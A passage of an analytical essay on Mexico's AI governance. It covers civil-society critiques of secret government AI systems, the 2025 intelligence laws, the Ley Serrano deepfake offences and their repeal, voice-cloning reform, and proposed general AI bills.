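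The military database is more alarming, although there is less evidence that it uses AI. According to the leaked documents, the joint staff of the defence ministry developed a system called SI2 that holds profiles of people of interest to the armed forces, including activists, communications professionals, businesspeople, politicians, members of migrant caravans, and suspected members of criminal and terrorist groups. The documents mention adding AI later. R3D has found no evidence that the armed forces assessed the system's effect on rights.

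R3D says that authorities have classified the purposes and limits of the AI they use. Its evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because the tax authority published what its models are for, but the claim fits the security agencies better. WIRED found that the National Guard acknowledged using AI without specifying why, while the Financial Intelligence Unit and the federal prosecutor's office classified the information. The prosecutor's office argued that disclosure could help attackers manipulate its models. This is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a much weaker one for hiding what the models are used for.

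EFF and ARTICLE 19's *Aportación técnica en el marco de la audiencia temática regional*, prepared for a hearing of the Inter-American Commission in March 2025, supports R3D on the wider lack of transparency. ARTICLE 19 studied five Latin American countries, including Mexico, and found no central register of public-sector AI in any of them. Confidentiality agreements often covered the contracts.

### Reasons that citizens can contest

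R3D's most ambitious argument against this secrecy draws on the political philosopher John Rawls and on *How AI Destroys Institutions*, a 2026 article by the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey. It starts from the idea that a democratic state acts through institutions, such as police forces and public hospitals, that must treat people as free and equal. When an institution uses power over people, it must give them reasons based on the public interest and on rights. These reasons limit what officials can do and give people something to dispute.

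An opaque AI system makes it harder for officials to justify their decisions. Suppose an official refuses a benefit because a program scored the applicant as a risk. If he doesn't know how the program reached the score, he can report it but can't justify it. The developers chose which data to use and which errors to tolerate, but they don't have to answer to the applicant. R3D concludes that such decisions lose their legitimacy even when they are correct.

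A government could fix the secrecy and lack of review that R3D objects to by publishing how the system works and letting someone challenge the result. In places, R3D also makes a broader objection. It writes that decisions about people's rights depend on moral and social considerations that statistics can't capture, and that justice deals with individual cases and not averages. If that is right, the system would be unsuited to making such decisions even if its code were public.

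R3D's practical proposals are more moderate than this language. It asked for legislation imposing "democratic controls" on AI and wants rules that prevent abuse and ensure transparency, none of which would be needed if government had to give up AI altogether. On platform work, it accepts algorithmic management as long as a person decides on suspensions and dismissals. R3D therefore seems to oppose AI that is secret, cannot be reviewed, or makes the final decision about someone's rights, but to accept disclosed systems that assist officials.

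Human officials can be opaque too. A tax inspector who picks a file on a hunch gives the taxpayer no reasons, and a published formula may be easier to challenge than his hunch. This is a reasonable defense of a program that only decides whom to audit, because the inspector must still prove that tax is owed. It is a weaker defense if the score itself leads to a frozen account or a police stop, because the person suffers the consequence before anyone has to give a reason. This is often the case in intelligence work, where many of the people affected never find out.

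### How the laws passed

R3D objects to both the content of these laws and how Congress made them. It says that it tried to contribute evidence of illegal surveillance by civilian and military agencies, but that Congress approved the package as the authorities had presented it. The June signatories similarly complained that Congress had held no open parliament.

The timetable supports them. The lower house passed the Intelligence Law on 25 June. The Senate followed on 1 July, by 67 votes to 29 with three abstentions, according to Mexico News Daily's *Senate grants Security Ministry broad data access powers, sparking ‘police state’ fears*. But R3D's director was already discussing the reform on the radio in February, so Congress could have held hearings in the four months before the vote.

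Legislators did amend the package, so R3D's complaint that nothing changed is too strong, but they did not add the controls on surveillance that R3D had asked for. Gaceta Parlamentaria's *Propuesta de modificación* (2025) shows that the board of the security committee proposed amendments to the Intelligence Law on the day of the lower-house vote. Pietrasanta herself reports that an early draft of the telecommunications law would have let a government agency block digital platforms, and that legislators removed the article after it drew public attention. According to Data Cívica, however, a late committee report on the same law added "intelligence bodies" to those with access to phone data.

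Its second complaint is that institutions that might later have corrected the laws have lost their independence. INAI had ordered the army to release its Pegasus contracts. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed abolishing the institute in February 2024, arguing that autonomous bodies cost too much. His successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, published the reform abolishing it that December. Her government later reported that the change had cut costs by 52 per cent and would save more than 500 million pesos a year, but did not explain the calculation.

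A government ministry for anti-corruption and good governance has taken over INAI's data protection work. A single minister heads it, whereas INAI's commissioners decided by vote. The new data protection law for companies also no longer requires an annual report to Congress. When a public body refuses a request about personal data, an internal control authority now hears the challenge. Pietrasanta wants an autonomous institute again, with members who decide collectively. That would help, but the Pegasus case suggests it would also need courts able to enforce its decisions.

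R3D calls for "substantive" participation by civil society groups with expertise in AI and human rights, but never defines the word. Its meaning is clearest from what R3D rejects. R3D doesn't count a press conference that announces a finished project, and it describes consultations as merely "testimonial" when technology companies reveal little and demand confidentiality agreements. Substantive participation would have to begin before the text or the purchase is settled, continue through design, use and evaluation, and give participants enough information to have some influence on the result.

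An elected majority may listen carefully to R3D and still vote against it, and R3D does not say how anyone could tell that apart from being ignored. One test would be to require a committee that rejects an expert proposal to publish its reasons. R3D does not propose this, but it would follow from its argument about public reasons. Under that rule, a committee in June 2025 would have had to explain why analysts should be able to search the platform without a judge's authorisation.

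## 2026: offences, copyright and a general AI law

On 18 November 2025, four months after Congress gave federal agencies new AI powers, the state of San Luis Potosí published three criminal offences covering some uses of AI. They soon became known as the Ley Serrano, after Héctor Serrano Cortés, the state deputy who promoted them.

### The Ley Serrano

The CNDH's *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad* (2025), a legal challenge by the National Human Rights Commission, reproduces the text.

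| Article | Conduct | Prison | Fine in penalty units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 Ter | Using AI to simulate a real person's appearance, voice, gestures or identity without consent | 1 to 3 years | 100 to 300 |
| 272 Bis | Making or spreading false AI content presented as real, to cause public alarm, where it could create a verifiable risk | 2 to 5 years | 200 to 400 |
| 272 Ter | Knowingly faking official statements or acts with AI, to alter public trust in institutions or endanger the state | 3 to 6 years | 300 to 600 |

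Judges could increase each penalty by up to half. Article 272 Bis allowed the increase if the person used a social network, which is how almost anyone would spread such content. Article 187 Ter did not require deception or a wish to harm, so someone who cloned a friend's voice for a birthday video, and disclosed that it was cloned, could have committed the offence unless a court accepted the video as art or parody.

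Each article exempted journalism, academic work, art, parody and political criticism unless the circumstances proved harmful intent. The exemption added very little to Articles 272 Bis and 272 Ter, because those offences already required that intent. It had some effect in Article 187 Ter, but a satirist who meant to damage a politician's reputation could still lose it. The CNDH (2025) had warned the state congress in November that the exemptions might force journalists, academics and social media users to prove their good purpose.

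The definition of AI also made it unclear who could be punished. It covered any algorithm that imitates human cognitive functions and can produce, alter or spread realistic content. The offences punished people who used AI to create or spread something. A person who reposts a video by hand is not obviously using AI, but a prosecutor could argue that the social network's recommendation algorithm fits the definition.

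This mattered because most of the people prosecutors pursued had only shared the content. Entre Líneas' *Encarcela SLP a periodistas por hacer contenido en IA* (2026), a reprint of an Agencia Reforma story, reports that on 21 May 2026 the authorities detained the journalists Eréndira Reyes Aguillón and Alejandra Hermosillo, who are mother and daughter, and Christian Herrera, who runs a page on local crime. Ten more people faced arrest warrants. According to the press freedom group Artículo 19, the case files concerned an AI video, made by someone else, about the governor's alleged links to a criminal group, and a photograph of his wife, a senator, with the governor of Sinaloa.

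A judge ordered three months of pre-trial detention for the two women on charges of misusing an image and committing an offence against identity. By 6 June the federal interior ministry had announced their release, Mercado (2026) reported in *Segob informa liberación de periodistas de San Luis Potosí*. Prosecutors accused Herrera of spreading disinformation and using AI to cause social fear.

The CNDH had challenged the law in the Supreme Court on 17 December 2025. It argued that the offences were too vague for people to know what they prohibited, that the conduct was not serious enough for criminal law, which should be a last resort, and that the threat of prison would discourage legitimate speech. R3D had complained that public human rights institutions put no check on the 2025 security package. In this case the CNDH did act, though against a state congress rather than the federal one.

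Serrano said in June that the law would stay in force unless the Court ruled otherwise, according to Pulso's *Ley Serrano, "vigente mientras la Corte no diga lo contrario"* (2026). The state congress said much the same, but on 30 July it passed a bill from the governor repealing all three articles. Estrada (2026), in *Congreso de San Luis Potosí deroga la Ley Serrano*, writes that the session began an hour and a half early and surprised some legislators.

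The Supreme Court is not known to have ruled on the CNDH's challenge. A repeal usually ends such a case, but the Court has made exceptions for criminal laws because a ruling can still help people already charged. Defendants can normally benefit from a repeal itself too. In August the state prosecutor's office was still studying what the repeal meant for these cases, according to Pulso's *Valora FGE consecuencias jurídicas para procesadas por "Ley Serrano"* (2026).

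Two other rulings suggest how the Court might have decided. It upheld a Sinaloa offence of using AI to manipulate a person's intimate sexual content without consent, El Reportero de la Comunidad reported. It struck down another state's cyber-harassment offence because words such as "offend" and "intimidate" were too broad, according to El Cronista. Altering "public trust in institutions" seems closer to the second. The harassment case dates from 2025, so the judges elected that year most likely decided it. The ruling is some evidence against R3D's prediction that the new judiciary will not protect rights, although one ruling on a state law doesn't show how the Court would treat federal surveillance.

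R3D said the Ley Serrano showed that Mexico lacks a clear AI policy and how that gap affects free expression. It has similarly written that AI is central to the North American trade agreement but absent from Mexico's strategic priorities. The criticism is fair but incomplete. A national policy could have guided the states on which harms needed new rules, but it would not have stopped a prosecutor from charging a governor's critics under a vague offence, which clearer drafting would have done more to prevent.

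García is not known to have commented on the law. However, *Libertad de expresión ante nuevas iniciativas a marcos normativos*, which Artículo 19 (2026) prepared for San Luis Potosí in September, cites a 2022 R3D report on content moderation that he co-wrote. The citation supports a principle from the Inter-American Commission that a judge who limits online speech should consider the effect on the whole internet as well as on the two parties.

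### Cloned voices and copyright

Article 187 Ter also covered voice cloning, which performers do want the law to stop. In July 2025 Mexican voice actors protested after the national electoral institute published a video that used a clone of the voice of José Lavat, an actor who died in 2018. A proposed reform of the federal copyright and labour laws would address cloned voices and images.

The performers' case is strong. A studio that has recorded an actor for one film can use the recordings to train a model and then produce new lines without hiring him again. Ordinary copyright does not fully protect him, because it covers works and recorded performances, and a cloned voice may say things he never recorded. The copyright law does require consent to use a person's portrait, but it is not clear that a voice counts as one. Written consent is also not always freely given, because an actor who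 refuses to sign away his voice may lose the job.

R3D warned that changes to the copyright law could worsen prior censorship, and that Congress must not encourage platforms to monitor users or remove content preventively. Since 2020, the law has let platforms avoid liability for an infringement by promptly removing the material once the rights holder notifies them. Platforms have good reason to remove anything doubtful, because they may have to pay if they leave up an unlawful clip and usually lose nothing by removing a lawful one.

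Cloned voices could make this worse. A platform that looked for them without waiting for complaints would have to compare the audio in every upload with a library of protected voices. The software could not determine whether an actor had consented, and it might flag a comedian's impression as a clone. Blocking a clip before anyone hears it would also come close to the prior censorship that the American Convention on Human Rights forbids in nearly all cases. García relied on the same convention in his earlier copyright brief.

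The labour half of the reform avoids this problem. A rule requiring studios to get separate written consent for a voice model, and to pay for each use, would bind the studio and the actor without anyone scanning uploads. It would not cover a stranger who clones the voice from a film, so actors need either copyright or a civil claim for that case. Congress could require a specific complaint and a judge's order before an upload is removed, with a fast procedure for obvious fakes. R3D would have less reason to object to this, although actors would get slower relief than they want.

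The reform was still before Congress when R3D issued its warning, and there is no known confirmation that it has since become law.

### The general bills and the constitution

Two senators from the governing coalition presented general AI bills about ten weeks apart. *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025) would cover the public and private sectors. *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026), presented in February, would make AI a fundamental pillar of development.

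The titles have legal consequences. In Mexico, a federal law governs federal matters, a "general" law divides responsibilities among the federation, the states and the municipalities, and a "national" law sets uniform rules for authorities throughout the country. Congress normally needs a specific clause in the constitution to pass a general or national law. Monreal's 2024 bill proposed a federal law, so this requirement was less of an obstacle.

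That explains the proposal to add AI to Article 73, which lists the powers of Congress. Artículo 19 argues that AI is already a federal matter because Article 73 covers information technology. In its view, San Luis Potosí exceeded its powers when it defined AI, classified AI products and set penalties for using AI. The Sinaloa ruling complicates this argument because the Court upheld a state offence that included its own definition of AI.

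If Artículo 19 is right, Congress could pass a federal AI law without first amending the constitution. An amendment would still help in regulating state and municipal police, who run many of the cameras that face-matching software would use. But giving Congress more exclusive power over AI would leave cautious states less able to restrict it while Congress delays.

Another proposal came from the Senate in April 2026, after ten months of consultation with experts. It followed bills from 2023 and 2024, although El Cronista calls it the first of its kind in Mexico. The proposal addresses non-consensual sexual deepfakes and the manipulation of elections by automated systems. It divides infringements into minor, serious and very serious. Very serious infringements include cognitive, political or electoral manipulation for ends contrary to democratic principles, and operating autonomous systems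 that could seriously harm people.

The proposal also covers a national authority for AI and neurorights, which protect a person's mental privacy and integrity against technology that reads or alters brain activity. Its three classes rank breaches by severity, whereas the EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk before anything goes wrong. A law can do both, but a hospital cannot learn from a scale of breaches alone what to check before it buys a system.

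None of these general bills is known to have become law or reached a vote in either chamber by December 2026. The Article 73 amendment also does not appear to have passed, since in September Artículo 19 was still relying on the older clause about information technology. R3D and García are not known to have commented on the Ruiz or Guerra bills, the Senate proposal or the amendment.

### The Senate proposal against R3D's demands

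This table compares the prohibitions that El Cronista describes with R3D's published positions. The judgements are the writer's, not R3D's.

| R3D's demand | What the prohibitions would do | What the law would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on security agencies | Little about a watchlist, since tracking people is not manipulating them | A judge's authorisation, and no blanket exemption for national security |
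| Prior impact assessment | Punish a breach after it happens | A study before purchase and during use |
| Disclosure | Help someone who has seen a deepfake of herself | Publication of each system's data, purpose and safeguards |
| Human review | Leave ordinary automated decisions alone | A qualified person who can change the result |
| An independent authority | Depend on who enforces them | Members whom the executive cannot choose or remove alone |
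| Remedy | Penalise the offender | Correction and compensation for the person harmed |

The mismatch is largest for government. R3D's inventory of state systems, which includes risk scores for taxpayers, contains no deepfakes or attempts to manipulate voters, so an agency could obey all the reported prohibitions and still classify people in secret.

Independence is the hardest of the six to provide by statute. Congress can create an authority with an ordinary law, but giving it the constitutional autonomy that INAI had requires an amendment. Since Congress would have to amend Article 73 of the constitution anyway, it could create an autonomous regulator at the same time. That would be politically awkward for a majority that abolished INAI in 2024.

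### When influence becomes manipulation

The ban on manipulation is the part of the proposal closest to R3D's recent work. In its *Comentarios*, R3D asked the Inter-American rapporteur to examine how AI affects freedom of thought, and offered four criteria for identifying undue manipulation case by case. They come from a 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief:

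- whether the person consented to the influence
- whether someone concealed it or left it unclear
- whether the influencer has much more power than the person influenced
- whether the influence is intended to harm, or does harm.

R3D accepts that everyday persuasion is legitimate and that nobody has a right to be shielded from other people's ideas. The criteria are meant to distinguish argument from interference with someone's ability to reason.

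The Senate's ban, as El Cronista reports it, depends on the purpose of the manipulation. A fake video from the 2024 presidential campaign, which showed Claudia Sheinbaum promising to close churches, is a fairly easy case under R3D's criteria. The makers hid the deception, viewers had not agreed to it, and it was meant to damage her with Catholic voters. Only the imbalance of power is doubtful, since an anonymous account may have less power than a presidential candidate. Under the Senate's wording, a prosecutor would also have to show an undemocratic end, and the makers could answer that they only wanted her to lose the election.

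Conversely, the criteria would cover a companion chatbot designed to keep lonely users talking, because the company knows far more than the user, the design is hidden, and R3D cites cases of emotional dependence and suicide. The reported ban might not cover it, because the company's purpose is profit, which isn't contrary to democratic principles.

Letting officials judge content by its purpose is also dangerous. Article 272 Ter in San Luis Potosí depended on an intent to alter public trust in institutions, which much political criticism tries to do. A government could describe an opponent's labelled satire as contrary to democratic principles. A test based on concealment protects such satire better, because the label makes clear what it is.

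R3D does not say whether all four of its criteria must be present or how to weigh them. Two of them, unequal power and lack of consent, also fit ordinary advertising, since almost every advertiser has more power than its audience and few people consent to seeing a billboard. The criteria are useful to a court examining one case, but a criminal offence built on them would be nearly as vague as the Ley Serrano. They would work better in a civil or administrative rule that applies only where there was concealment and reserves heavy penalties for proven harm.

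A ban on electoral manipulation passed now would probably come too late for the next federal elections, in June 2027. Artículo 19 points out that electoral rules must be in place at least 90 days before an electoral process starts, and the federal process normally starts in the September before the vote. It argues that the deadline also applies to criminal provisions if they effectively regulate elections.

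### Ten months of consultation

The Senate's consultation addresses part of R3D's complaint about participation, because it came before the text. Counting back ten months from April 2026 puts its start around June 2025, when the same Congress was passing the security package without an open parliament.

Whether the Senate's consultation was also substantive in R3D's sense depends on who attended, what they were told and what changed afterwards. R3D's *Comentarios*, written near the end of those ten months, do not mention it. R3D's complaint there is mainly about the executive, and a Senate hearing could address that complaint only if the resulting law required agencies to consult before buying AI systems.

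San Luis Potosí took the reverse order, creating offences first and holding forums only after repealing them. By then, at least one person had been jailed. At a forum in early September, experts warned about open-ended legal concepts and risks to free expression, according to Pulso's *Muchas dudas, en foro sobre regulación de la IA* (2026). Within days, Serrano said he would no longer promote AI regulation or organise forums on it, as Pulso's *Serrano tira la toalla en IA* (2026) reported.

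### The case against new rules

Technology companies have objected most consistently to disclosure. R3D says when it asks them about risk assessments, moderation systems or algorithms, they cite intellectual property and the advantage rivals would gain, then refer R3D to general annual reports. According to R3D, companies have also said openly that civil society is no longer a priority for them.

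The commercial concern is partly legitimate, since a competitor could learn something from a full description of a model. But neither this concern nor the federal prosecutors' argument for secrecy justifies hiding what a system is for or whether anyone has assessed its effect on rights. A regulator could examine the technical details in confidence and publish its conclusions. It would not need the company's permission to report a problem, as outside reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement would.

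A broader objection is that Mexico already has enough law. This is a good argument when it comes to harmful speech, and Artículo 19 makes a version of it. People can demand a right of reply to false information, or sue for moral damage if the publisher knew the material was false or showed reckless disregard for the truth. These remedies put nobody in prison, but they are slow and work badly against an anonymous account whose owner the victim can't identify.

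The argument is weaker for AI in government, because the right to object to automated decisions and the amparo both depend on someone knowing that an agency used an AI system. The disclosure R3D demands would give people the information they need to use Mexico's existing laws.
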